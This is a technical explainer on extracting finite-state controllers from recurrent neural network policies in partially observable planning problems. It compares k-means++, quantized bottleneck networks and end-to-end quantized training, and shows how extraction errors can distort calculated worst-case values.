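# Extracting finite-state controllers from recurrent neural network policies, and how extraction errors distort the worst case

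## Why turn a recurrent policy into a finite-state controller?

A finite-state controller chooses actions using a memory limited to a fixed, finite set of nodes. A recurrent neural network (RNN) can do the same job, but its memory is a vector of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Extraction means building a finite-state controller that imitates a given RNN. Researchers in planning and formal verification do this mainly because they can calculate how a small controller will perform in a known model of the environment, and how badly it could perform if the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. For the network, they can only run trials. However, the calculation applies to the controller, so after a bad extraction, the calculated worst case may reflect copying errors and be a poor guide to the network.

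### A cue, a corridor and a junction

The usual toy problem for memory is the T-maze, which Bakker used to test a recurrent agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. The agent starts at the end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the exit lies up or down. It can see the sign only from that first cell, and every later cell looks the same until the junction, where it has to turn. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a hallway of length ten and rewards of +4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.

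A smaller version of the task uses costs in place of rewards. It has the sign cell, then three corridor cells, then the junction, where the exit is up or down with equal chance. Each attempt to step forward has a cost of 1. A correct turn also has a cost of 1, while a wrong turn has a cost of 11 because it leads a long way round. Either turn ends the episode.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a model in which an agent acts on observations without seeing the true state. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, define one by six ingredients:

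- a set of states *S*, here eleven (five cells times two exit positions, plus one state for having left the maze);
- a set of actions *A*: forward, turn up, turn down;
- a transition function *T*, where *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of landing in *s′* after action *a* in state *s*;
- a set of observations *Z*: sign up, sign down, corridor, junction, and finally the exit;
- an observation function *O*, which assigns an observation to each state;
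- a cost *C*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action.

What makes the problem partially observable is that *O* gives six different states the same observation, "corridor".

The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy is any rule that maps histories to probability distributions over actions. Histories get long, so theorists often replace them with the belief, the probability distribution over states given the history. After action *a* and new observation *z′*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

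$$b'(s') \;\propto\; [O(s')=z'] \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The bracket equals 1 if state *s′* would produce the observation *z′* and 0 otherwise, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. In the maze, the belief about the exit starts at fifty-fifty and becomes certain at the first sign. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, recall the standard result that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that keeps only the belief can act as well as one that keeps the whole history.

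Remembering the sign halves the agent's average penalty. An agent that remembers it incurs a penalty of 4 for the walk and 1 for the turn, for a total of 5. An agent that reacts only to its current observation has to guess at the junction, so it incurs 4 for the walk and an average of 6 for the turn, for an average total of 10.

### Two ways to remember

An RNN policy holds its memory in a hidden state *h*, a vector of *d* real numbers (sixteen in the networks that Galesloot and colleagues train). After each observation, the network computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the observation. A final layer then computes a score for each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Training sets the weights of both the update and the final layer, without anyone specifying what the hidden state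 should store.

A finite-state controller (FSC) is a tuple ⟨*N*, *n*₀, δ, η⟩ consisting of a finite set of nodes, an initial node, an action function and a memory update. The maze needs only two nodes, U and D, and the controller starts in U. The observation "sign up" moves it to U, "sign down" moves it to D, and any other observation leaves the node unchanged. The controller's action is "forward" everywhere except at the junction, where it turns up if it is in U and down if it is in D.

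| | RNN policy | Finite-state controller |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | hidden state *h* in ℝ^*d* | node *n* in a finite set *N* |
| Start | an initial vector | the initial node *n*₀ |
| Memory update | a trained function of *h* and *z* | a table, η(*n*, *z*) |
| Action | softmax layer applied to the new *h* | a distribution δ(· \| *n*, *z*) |

Definitions of a finite-state controller differ slightly between authors. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Lexpop framework, allows both the action and the memory update to be random.

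Two nodes amount to one bit of memory, the least any policy could use here. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, study the general question of how much a recurrent policy must remember to reproduce a given expert. They point out that in corridors the current action is a misleading guide to what the policy must remember. The expert walks forward whichever sign it saw, so the sign doesn't affect any step of the walk, but the policy must remember it until the end. On a related memory benchmark, they certify that the required number of bits does not depend on the length of the delay. However, none of their 32 runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps learned to carry those bits well enough to pass their test of sufficient memory.

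### Calculating a value and estimating one

Once someone fixes the controller, nothing in the maze is left to choose. Pair each state with each node and the result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many situations with known probabilities. The maze has eleven states and the controller two nodes, which makes 22 pairs, and the agent can reach twelve of them. The expected remaining cost *V* from each pair satisfies one equation:

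$$V(s,n) = \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, O(s)) \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', n') \Big], \qquad n' = \eta(n, O(s))$$

With *V* equal to 0 at the exit, the correct node at the junction has value 1, the cell before it has value 2, and so on back to 5 at the start. Larger problems use the same method but need a computer. One drone-navigation model of Hudák and colleagues has 520,000 states, and the smaller controllers they extract for it have three nodes, so the chain has at most about 1.6 million state-node pairs. They analyze the chain with Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models.

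Doing the same with the network means pairing each state with each hidden state, and the hidden states may never repeat. This hardly matters in the maze as described, because there are only two possible walks and both can be checked. It matters more if the floor is slippery, so that a step forward succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent may then observe "corridor" any number of times, and each repetition can change the hidden vector to a value it has never had before. The controller's chain grows by only one reachable pair (the agent has slipped in the first cell and already noted "sign down"), and its expected cost is 4/0.8 + 1 = 6. Beliefs have the same problem as hidden states. Each slip slightly changes the agent's probabilities for which corridor cell it occupies, so there are infinitely many beliefs, although these differences don't affect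 what the agent should do.

Existing attempts to verify the network directly work by translating it into constraints for a general-purpose solver. According to *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), these methods scale exponentially in the number of variables and work only for networks built from one simple kind of unit, the rectified linear unit, which excludes the commonly used gated networks.

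People therefore estimate a network's value by simulation. Hudák and colleagues use 512 independent runs, typically cut off after 600 steps. This is adequate for estimating an average in a single, fully specified environment, and they consider the estimates statistically reliable.

### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Simulation does much worse once the environment is uncertain. The probability of 0.8 for the slippery floor was perhaps estimated from a few dozen trials, which might support only a range, say 0.5 to 0.8. A robust POMDP therefore replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set 𝒯, which contains every transition function whose probabilities stay within the stated intervals. In the aircraft-collision benchmark of Galesloot and colleagues, for example, intervals from 0.6 to 0.8 describe how responsive the pilot is and how likely the intruding aircraft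 is to change direction.

A cautious planner then imagines an opponent, by convention called nature, who picks from the set whatever hurts the agent most. Write *J* for the expected cost of a policy π under one particular transition function *T*. The robust value of the policy is its cost under nature's best choice:

$$J^{\pi}_{\mathcal{T}} \;=\; \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \, J^{\pi}_{T}$$

The symbol "sup" is in effect a maximum. On the slippery floor, nature picks 0.5, so the two-node controller's robust value is 4/0.5 + 1 = 9, while the guessing agent's is 14. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest robust value. If a problem has rewards instead of costs, the worst case is a minimum, and the planner tries to maximize it.

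The worst-case probabilities generally depend on the policy, which matters a great deal in practice. The maze is too simple to show this, because a more slippery floor is bad for any policy that has to go down the corridor.

Each simulation tests only one transition function, and an interval contains infinitely many. Even a finite set of candidates can be too large to simulate. Hudák and colleagues work with hidden-model POMDPs, which are finite families of POMDPs where any member may be the true environment, and one of their families has 12,000 members. At 512 runs per member, evaluating a single policy would take over six million simulations. The planner would then pick the worst of 12,000 noisy averages, which will often reflect an unlucky sample rather than the worst environment. Galesloot and colleagues call the analytic worst case of an RNN policy intractable. For a finite-state controller,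 the planner can compute it, under some assumptions about nature's freedom, by solving a version of the equation above that includes nature's choice. The bad environment this identifies can then be used for further training.

### Why not search for a controller directly?

Finding a good controller directly, without first training a neural network, is difficult. Exact search is ruled out because, for the objectives considered here, it is undecidable whether any policy achieves a given expected cost in a POMDP. Planners therefore settle for good controllers of limited size, and many methods for finding them require someone to fix the number of nodes, and sometimes the links between them, in advance.

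Training an RNN first makes the result depend less on the choice of controller size. Galesloot and colleagues compared rFSCNet, their algorithm that trains an RNN and extracts controllers from it, with an established solver based on sequential convex programming (SCP), which needs the controller's structure in advance. On a pursuit problem called Intercept, SCP reached a robust cost of 31.57 with three nodes but 101.12 with nine. A nine-node controller can always imitate a three-node one, so the solver presumably got stuck in a poor local optimum. rFSCNet's median on Intercept was 47.82, worse than SCP's three-node result. On the aircraft problem, rFSCNet's median robust cost stayed between 102.95 and 103.75 as the permitted memory went from three nodes to sixteen, while SCP's ranged from 115.88 to 157.20.

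There is also some evidence that recurrent networks learn to store the information needed for good decisions. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in T-mazes and a hill-climbing task, and measured how much information the hidden states carried about the belief. During training, that information increased for the variables that mattered to good decisions and decreased for the others. This is a correlation, and it does not show that the hidden states form a few distinct groups, but it gives some reason to hope that a few nodes could replace them.

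Policies with discrete memory can be hard to train from scratch. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train good ones for Atari games, even though ordinary recurrent networks learned the games with relative ease. Researchers therefore train a network with continuous memory, which suits gradient descent, then discretise its hidden states, by clustering or a similar method, and use the resulting controller for calculations.

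Researchers in POMDP planning first used this idea to obtain safety guarantees. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) restricted a network's strategy to finite memory so that a model checker could test it against formal requirements. The memory structure was designed by hand for each application. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) automated this step by extracting the memory structure from the network itself.

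The guarantee always applies to the controller, not the network. If the controller is deployed in the aircraft, a poor imitation lowers performance, but the calculated number is still correct. If someone wants to judge the network, or decide what to train it on next, the number's reliability depends on the extraction's fidelity, meaning how closely the controller reproduces the network's actions or its value. Fidelity can be high. On the drone model, the networks of Hudák and colleagues reached the target with an estimated probability of 0.61 and the extracted controllers with a verified 0.58, compared with 0.40 for Saynt, a leading conventional solver. On a rock-sampling model, the extraction was about as faithful (−48.17 for the networks, −48.70 for the smaller controllers), but the policy it copied was mediocre, since Saynt scored −36.91.

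Interpretability researchers instead want controllers because people can read them. A vector of real numbers updated by gates has no obvious meaning, while a diagram with three nodes can show what a policy uses its memory for. Koul and colleagues extracted a machine with three memory states and ten observation symbols from a network that played perfect Pong. The diagram showed that each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the policy was not using its memory. Their Bowling policy ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves, which is not obvious from watching it. But small machines are not always easy to read. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that shrinking a machine to its minimum size merges game situations that look quite different to a human. They preferred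 to start from the unshrunk machine, which had 383 states for Pong.

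## Which ways of discretising hidden states have been tried?

Building a controller from a recurrent network requires deciding which hidden vectors count as the same node. In the maze, a good division puts all vectors that follow "sign up" in one group and all that follow "sign down" in another. In harder problems nobody knows the right groups in advance, so researchers divide the vectors by a general rule. The rules they have tried differ in what they minimize and how many nodes they allow.

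### Grids and clusters in the 1990s

Early work on extraction dealt with grammars. Researchers trained small recurrent networks to accept only strings of symbols that obeyed some rule, such as having an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A finite automaton, which resembles a finite-state controller whose only actions are "accept" and "reject", can follow such a rule exactly, so researchers could compare the extracted machine with a known right answer.

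The simplest method divides the space of hidden vectors into a grid. Each number in a vector stays within fixed limits, so the vectors lie in a box with one dimension per number. *State-space partition methods*, part of an online text on automaton extraction, describes the version that Giles and colleagues used in 1992. They divided each edge of an *n*-dimensional box into *q* equal parts, which gave *q*^*n* cells. The cell containing the initial vector became the initial state. They then ran the network on input strings, and each cell it entered for the first time became a new state. With sixteen numbers per vector and only two parts per edge, there are 65,536 cells, although the network may visit very few of them. The bigger problem is that the cell boundaries are fixed, so one can split a group of vectors that all store the same information.

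Clustering sets the boundaries based on the data. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) applied clustering algorithms to the outputs of a trained network's state neurons and built automata from the clusters. Their algorithm could extract several different automata, depending on how they drew the clusters.

This works best if the vectors already form distinct groups. In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) found that their networks tended to form clusters, but that the clusters became unstable as the test strings got longer. They therefore discretised during training, moving the hidden vector to the nearest corner of the box at every step. This makes training harder because a tiny change in a weight usually changes neither the nearest corner nor the error, so gradient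 descent has no slope to follow.

Researchers either fit the discretisation after training the network, which they now call post hoc, or train the two together, which they call end-to-end.

### k-means++

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the rFSCNet paper, tested two post hoc methods and one end-to-end method. The network learns to imitate a supervision policy, which a fast approximate planner computes for one particular POMDP. The training histories come from 256 simulations of that policy, each up to 200 steps long. Running the trained network over these histories produces up to 51,200 hidden vectors of sixteen numbers each, which the post hoc methods take as data.

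The first of these is k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm. Given a set *H* of vectors and a number *k*, it looks for a set *C* of *k* centers that makes the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest center as small as possible:

$$\varphi(C) = \sum_{h \in H} \min_{c \in C} \lVert h - c \rVert^2$$

All the vectors with the same nearest center form a cluster, and each cluster becomes a node. Dividing φ by the number of vectors gives the average variance within clusters.

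Finding the best centers is NP-hard, so in practice people use Lloyd's algorithm. It assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase φ, and there are finitely many ways to divide the vectors, so the process always stops, but it can stop at a very poor solution if the starting centers were badly placed.

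Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, improved the start. They choose the first center uniformly at random from the data. For each later center, they give every vector *h* a probability proportional to *D*(*h*)², its squared distance to the nearest center chosen so far:

$$P(h) = \frac{D(h)^2}{\sum_{h' \in H} D(h')^2}$$

A vector far from all existing centers is therefore likely to become the next center. On synthetic data with 25 well-separated groups and *k* = 25, the final φ averaged 15.8 with this seeding and about 48,000 with uniformly random seeding. Random seeding often leaves two groups sharing a center, and Lloyd's iteration then never splits them.

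They also proved a guarantee. If φ_OPT is the lowest possible value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi] \le 8(\ln k + 2)\,\varphi_{\mathrm{OPT}}$$

The bound holds after the seeding alone, and Lloyd's iteration never makes the clustering worse. For nine nodes, the factor is about 34. Makarychev, Reddy and Shan (2020), in *Improved Guarantees for k-means++ and k-means++ Parallel*, reduced the constant in the bound from 8 to 5, which lowers the factor to about 21. These are worst-case factors, and the algorithm usually does much better.

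The guarantee concerns distances between vectors, but extracting a good controller depends on which actions the vectors lead to. Nearby vectors can lead to different actions. Suppose a network for the maze has a hidden vector of two numbers. The first tracks how far the agent has walked, and is −0.8, 0 and 0.8 in the three corridor cells. The second stores the sign, as 0.1 for up and −0.1 for down. The final layer can still use the sign by giving the second number a very large weight.

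The corridor has six vectors, which occur equally often. Dividing them by sign gives the perfect two-node controller, with φ = 2.56. But the lowest φ for two clusters is 0.70, which comes from separating the first cell's vectors from those of the other two cells. A controller with those nodes has lost the sign by the time it reaches the junction, so its average penalty is 10 instead of 5.

Using three, four or five clusters instead of two doesn't help, because the clustering with the lowest φ still puts "up" and "down" in the same cluster in at least one cell, and the agent has to walk through every cell. The lowest-φ clustering keeps the sign only with six clusters, three times as many as the task needs.

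The seeding has the same bias. If the first center is the "up" vector from the first cell, the "down" vector from that cell has a 0.6% chance of becoming the second center, while there is a 79% chance that one of the two vectors from the last cell does. Real networks may well store important information in larger differences than this one does, but the k-means objective does not require it.

### The quantized bottleneck network

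The other post hoc method uses a quantized bottleneck network (QBN), which Koul and colleagues introduced. A QBN is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, with a middle layer that can take only a few discrete values. An encoder *E* compresses the hidden vector *h* to *B* numbers between −1 and 1. A rounding function *q* then replaces each of these with −1, 0 or 1, and the resulting string of *B* values is the node. Finally, a decoder *D* computes an approximation of the original vector from the node alone:

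$$\hat h = D(q(E(h)))$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the mean squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*. The networks can be tiny. With *B* = 2, Galesloot and colleagues' encoder maps sixteen numbers to two through layers of sixteen and eight units, and the decoder has the same layers in reverse order.

Rounding prevents the encoder from learning, which is the problem that Zeng and colleagues faced. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each weight affects the error, multiplies slopes layer by layer, and a rounding function has slope zero almost everywhere. The usual fix is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if rounding left the number unchanged. If the encoder outputs 0.4, which rounds to 0, and a larger value would lower the error, training adjusts the weights to raise the output. Once the output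 passes 0.5, it rounds to 1. These gradients are not the true ones, but Koul and colleagues found them quite effective for QBNs.

A smaller fix concerns the value 0. The usual way to keep the encoder's outputs between −1 and 1 is the function tanh, which is steepest at zero. Its outputs therefore move quickly away from zero as the input changes, and the encoder has difficulty learning to produce the middle value. Koul and colleagues replace it with

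$$f(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

The flattened version of tanh also runs from −1 to 1, but its slope at zero is 0. If each output is rounded to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1, tanh gives 0 for inputs between about −0.55 and 0.55, and the flattened version gives 0 for inputs between about −0.80 and 0.80.

The number of possible nodes follows from the design. If β is the set of values that each unit can take, then

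$$|N| = |\beta|^{B}$$

In a QBN, two three-valued units give nine nodes, and three such units give 27. Units restricted to −1 and 1 give 4, 8 or 16 nodes for two, three or four units. Galesloot and colleagues therefore ran their QBN experiments on memory size with limits of 3, 4, 8, 9 and 16 nodes. The final controller can be smaller because they remove unreachable nodes.

### What Koul and colleagues did with it

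In the original method, Koul and colleagues train the QBN and then insert it into the recurrent loop, so that at every step the network receives the approximation *ĥ* in place of *h*. The approximation is imperfect and can change the network's behavior, so the method allows for fine-tuning, in which the modified network learns to match the original network's action probabilities. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training it only to choose the same action.

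Atari games have practically unlimited observations, so a second QBN discretises the features extracted from the screen. Running the modified network produces a list of the node strings that occur and a table of which string follows which after each observation. A standard minimization algorithm then merges equivalent states, and observations that always have the same effect are also merged.

They first tried this on problems where they knew the right machine, including seven standard test grammars. For the grammar with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, a QBN with eight units gave a machine with 96% accuracy, which still had 115 states after minimization. With sixteen units, the accuracy was 100% and minimization reduced the machine from 316 states to 4, the true minimum. Minimization merges only states that behave identically, so it can't merge states that differ because of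 errors. A coarser discretisation can therefore lead to a larger final controller.

Another test used Tracker, a POMDP in which the agent needs both its observations and its memory. With the smallest QBNs, accuracy stayed at 98% even after fine-tuning. Inserting either QBN alone gave perfect performance, so the loss came from the two sets of errors combining.

The Atari experiments used 64 or 128 three-valued units for the memory. With 64 units there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations of values, but the networks visited only a tiny fraction of these. The Pong machine had 373 states and 372 observations before minimisation, which reduced it to three states. In four of the six games, the discretised network matched or nearly matched the original network's score.

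The two failures were Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout, the original network scored 773. Inserting the QBNs cut this to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it only to between 377 and 423. Koul and colleagues traced the losses in both games to poor reconstruction in rare situations. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The discretised network didn't press it, and the game timed out.

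Both k-means and the QBN minimise an average squared error, which gives very little weight to rare situations, however important they are. Koul and colleagues tried to get more varied data by making the network choose random actions 30% of the time during part of each training run, but this wasn't enough. rFSCNet has a related weakness, because the histories used for fitting come from the supervision policy. If the network makes a mistake that the supervision policy would not have made, its hidden vectors may lie in a region that the clustering data didn't cover.

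### From Atari to POMDP planning

Carr and colleagues adapted the QBN for POMDP controllers in 2020. Their POMDPs have finitely many observations, so they dropped the second QBN and discretised only the memory, inserting the QBN just before the softmax layer. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) used the same design. With *B* three-valued units, the controller can have at most 3^*B* nodes, and only the combinations of unit values that appear in simulated runs become nodes. Carr and colleagues start with few units and add more if the controller isn't good enough, whereas Koul's experiments used minimization to reduce the controller's size.

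Galesloot and colleagues largely follow this design, but they build the controller from the known model of the POMDP instead of from simulated runs. Their algorithm also keeps training the network on new environments, so it has to refit the QBN as the hidden vectors change. On the aircraft problem and a grid world called Avoid, they found that the reconstruction loss rose while the network's training loss fell. They suggest that the hidden vectors gradually spread over more of the available space, which makes them harder to compress.

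That is plausible, but a rise in the loss is weak evidence that the nodes are getting worse. Doubling every distance between the vectors would quadruple the squared error without changing the groups. Dividing the loss by the total variance of the hidden vectors would show whether the compression had become less accurate.

### Training the discretisation with the policy

The third option in rFSCNet, called QRNN for quantized RNN, has the same bottleneck but does away with the reconstruction loss. The gradient of the policy's own training loss updates the encoder and decoder along with the rest of the network. The supervision policy always picks one definite action *a**, so the loss at each step is

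$$-\log \pi^{\phi}(a^{*} \mid \text{history})$$

where φ now stands for the network's weights. The loss is zero when the network gives *a** a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls.

This objective does penalise forgetting the sign in the maze. A network that has forgotten the sign can do no better at the junction than give each turn a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while a network that remembers it can bring the loss close to zero. The distance between the hidden vectors that the two signs produce doesn't matter. The network's memory is also already discrete by the end of training, so there is no separate continuous policy that the discretisation could copy badly.

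In practice, the training is unstable. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to using the network's training gradients to update the QBN, and the QRNN runs failed altogether on two of their four benchmarks. The maze suggests a possible reason. The error appears only at the junction, but correcting it means changing what the network stored at the sign, so the gradient has to pass back through the rounding at every corridor step. Each pass relies on the straight-through approximation, and the histories Galesloot and colleagues use can be 200 steps long. Koul and colleagues' failure to train discrete-memory networks from scratch on Atari is consistent with this explanation. Their fine-tuning also trains for the right actions, but it starts from a network that already plays well and a QBN that already reconstructs its memory fairly closely.

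### What each method minimizes, and how many nodes it allows

| Method | What it minimizes | When the fitting happens | Possible number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means++ | squared distance to the nearest center | after training | any number up to *k* |
| QBN, post hoc | squared reconstruction error | after training | up to 2^*B* or 3^*B* |
| QBN with fine-tuning (Koul and colleagues) | reconstruction error, then difference in action probabilities | after training, with further changes to the network | up to 3^*B*, then reduced by minimization |
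| QRNN | the policy's training loss | during training | up to 2^*B* or 3^*B* |

k-means++ and the post hoc QBN are closer than they look. A QBN with nine nodes can produce only nine different reconstructions, and these play the same role as nine centers. Its squared error on a given set of hidden vectors can therefore never be lower than that of the best nine centers. A QBN can still beat k-means++ on a particular run, since k-means++ doesn't always find the best centers. But for a small controller, there is no reason to expect the QBN's nodes to be better at preserving the policy's actions, because neither method takes the actions into account.

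The QBN has two advantages. It can represent a very large number of possible nodes without storing a center for each one, which Koul and colleagues needed for Atari. It also works with gradient descent, so users can train it further on the policy's actions, as in fine-tuning and the QRNN.

k-means++ gives finer control over size. Its user can ask for ten nodes, whereas the next size up from nine is sixteen for a QBN with two-valued units and 27 with three-valued ones. There is also some theoretical support for asking for a few extra centers. Makarychev and colleagues proved bounds that compare *k* + Δ centers with the best possible *k*. For sixteen centers measured against the best nine, the expected φ is at most about 7.8 times the optimum, compared with 21 times for nine centers. The price is a larger Markov chain to analyze. For the network in the corridor example, asking for six clusters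 when the task needs only two would have saved the sign.

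## How do clusters become a controller, and where do errors enter?

Clustering the hidden vectors produces only a list of nodes. A controller also needs an action distribution and a next node for every combination of node and observation. In rFSCNet, Galesloot and colleagues obtain both by running the network for one step from each cluster.

### Filling in the controller's tables

Write *g*(*h*, *z*) for the network's memory update, which combines the old hidden vector *h* with the observation *z* to give a new vector. Write σ(*h*) for the action probabilities that the final layers compute from a vector. The construction goes like this:

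1. Run the trained network over the simulated histories and record its hidden vector after each step. Only the latest round of simulations counts, because Galesloot and colleagues found that this gave the most stable results.
2. Cluster the recorded vectors. Each cluster becomes a node.
3. Choose one vector *c*ₙ to stand for each node *n*. For k-means++ this is the cluster's center, and for a QBN it is the vector that the decoder reconstructs from the node.
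4. For every node *n* and every observation *z*, compute the updated vector *ĥ* = *g*(*c*ₙ, *z*).
5. Find the cluster that *ĥ* belongs to. That is the next node, η(*n*, *z*).
6. Compute σ(*ĥ*). That is the action distribution, δ(· | *n*, *z*).
7. Start the controller in the node that the network's initial vector belongs to, and delete any nodes it can never reach from there.

The list of observations comes from the POMDP model, so the tables cover every observation. The network can process all the observations for a node in one batch, so a nine-node controller takes nine passes, even for the grid world Avoid, which has 6,968 observations.

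The two-number network from the corridor example shows what comes out, with one change: the first number now alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 as the agent walks, and no action depends on it. The second still stores the sign, as 0.1 or −0.1. On the way to the junction, the vector takes the four values (±0.9, ±0.1) equally often. With two clusters, there are two natural ways to divide them:

| | Split by the sign | Split by the first number |
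|---|---|---|
| Centers | (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) | (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0) |
| Total squared distance | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 |
| Next node after "corridor" | the same node | the other node |
| Action at the junction | up from one node, down from the other | up or down, with probability ½ each |
| Expected cost in the maze | 5 | 10 |

The k-means objective favors the right-hand column by a factor of 81. The resulting controller keeps perfect track of whether the agent has taken an odd or even number of steps, which is useless, and picks a turn at random at the junction. The choice is random because averaging 0.1 and −0.1 puts the cluster center at 0, where the final layer gives both turns the same score.

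### Errors in a single step

The error in this example comes from merging vectors that must produce different outputs later. In automata theory, as *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) notes, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. The corridor vectors for the two signs fail this test because their outputs differ when a later input is "junction".

Replacing a cluster with its center can also give the network a vector it has never produced. If the vectors in a cluster form a ring, for example, the center is in the empty middle. Training does not control what the network does from there. This is not always harmful. The network never produces the center (0, 0.1) in the left-hand column either, but the controller works because only the second number matters.

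A QBN has a version of this problem because, in Galesloot and colleagues' design, the nodes include every possible combination of unit values, even those that no recorded vector produced. If an update leads to one of these nodes, the controller continues from the decoder's output for a combination that never appeared in the data. With k-means++, by contrast, every cluster contains at least one recorded vector.

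The initial vector can also introduce errors. The controller starts from the cluster center nearest to that vector, and this center may represent a situation that normally arises in the middle of an episode.

The current observation, however, enters the network unchanged, so rounding distorts only the memory. If a network doesn't use its memory, the extracted controller reproduces it exactly, even with a single node. The network also computes the action from the updated vector before that vector is rounded, so a new observation can affect the action even if the next node doesn't record it.

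Koul and colleagues' method is less protected from these errors. It rounds the observation features as well as the memory, and attaches the action to the rounded memory state. Their machines therefore need at least one state for each action the policy uses, which is why the Pong machine has three states although it doesn't use its memory. In the Tracker task, where the errors of the two QBNs combined, the minimized machine had 50 states, while the true one has ten.

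### How errors carry forward

The controller rounds its memory at every step, so each update starts from a vector that is already slightly wrong. Whether this matters depends on what the network does to small differences. Suppose the network and the controller receive the same observations, and let *e*ₜ be the distance after *t* steps between the network's vector and the center that the controller uses in its place. If rounding never moves a vector by more than *r*, and the update never stretches the distance between two vectors by more than a factor *L*, then

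$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + r$$

If *L* is below 1 and the error starts no larger than *r*, the error never exceeds *r*/(1 − *L*). This limit is 2*r* for *L* = 0.5 and 10*r* for *L* = 0.9. For *L* = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is more than 1,100*r*, which is too large to be useful.

An *L* below 1 is desirable, but it also makes a network lose information about earlier inputs. With *L* = 0.9, the vectors for the two signs get at least 10% closer at every corridor step, and after 100 steps the gap is less than 1/37,000 of its original size. To retain the sign for that long, a network has to keep two regions of vectors apart while pulling stray vectors back into the region they came from. Rounding then does little harm as long as it leaves the vector in the right region, but if it moves the vector into the wrong one, the network keeps it there.

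The inequality also assumes that both policies see the same observations. Once the controller takes a different action from the network, the agent may end up somewhere else and see different observations, which makes the comparison much less meaningful.

### Pairs that the data never contained

The clusters in rFSCNet come from at most 51,200 simulated steps. On Avoid, nine nodes and 6,968 observations make 62,712 node-observation pairs. Even if no pair occurred twice, at least 11,512 would be missing from the data. The number is probably much larger, since common pairs occur many times. The aircraft problem has only 37 observations, so nine nodes make 333 pairs.

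Many of the missing pairs on Avoid may be impossible. If a node records that a patrol is far away, the agent won't see that patrol next to it one step later, so the table entry for that pair doesn't matter. The pairs to worry about are possible but rare. Their entries in the controller look like any others, although the latest simulations never contained those combinations of memory and observation.

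Galesloot and colleagues require the lower end of every probability interval to be above zero, so nature can't make a possible transition impossible. The same pairs can therefore occur under the controller in every environment in the uncertainty set. But nature can change how often they occur, so a pair that is rare in the simulations may be common in the worst case.

Koul and colleagues build their table from simulated runs instead, so it has entries only for the combinations of memory state and observation that occurred. For the Pong machine before minimization, the table has 373 × 372 = 138,756 cells. Nearly all of them must be empty, because the game is deterministic and the same situations keep recurring.

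Empty cells show where nobody has tested the network. But a controller with gaps can't be used to calculate a value, because the calculation requires an action and a next node wherever the agent might end up. Galesloot and colleagues therefore have a good reason to use the model, although the finished table doesn't show which entries are guesses.

Minimization can also fill empty cells with guesses. Koul and colleagues use a 1959 algorithm for machines with incomplete transition tables. It treats an empty cell as compatible with anything, so it can merge two states as long as no recorded transition contradicts the merger. This is safe in a deterministic game, where only the situations in the table will occur, but it may not be in a random environment, where others could.

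Results from Danesh and colleagues fit this explanation. They applied the same minimization to machines for seven deterministic Atari games, and every score stayed the same. In Lunar Lander, a landing task with random variation, one machine's score fell from 180.4 to 165 and the other's from 204.9 to 147. Scores vary in a random task, so some of the drop may be noise.

### Is there a finite machine in the network at all?

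Kolen argued that the network may not have a finite set of memories, and that the extraction method can create the machine it is supposed to find. This challenges the assumption made so far, that such a set exists and a bad extraction misses it.

His main argument concerns networks with *L* above 1. He built a network with three recurrent units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Making the clusters smaller only delays this, because any cluster of more than one point contains vectors whose outputs eventually differ.

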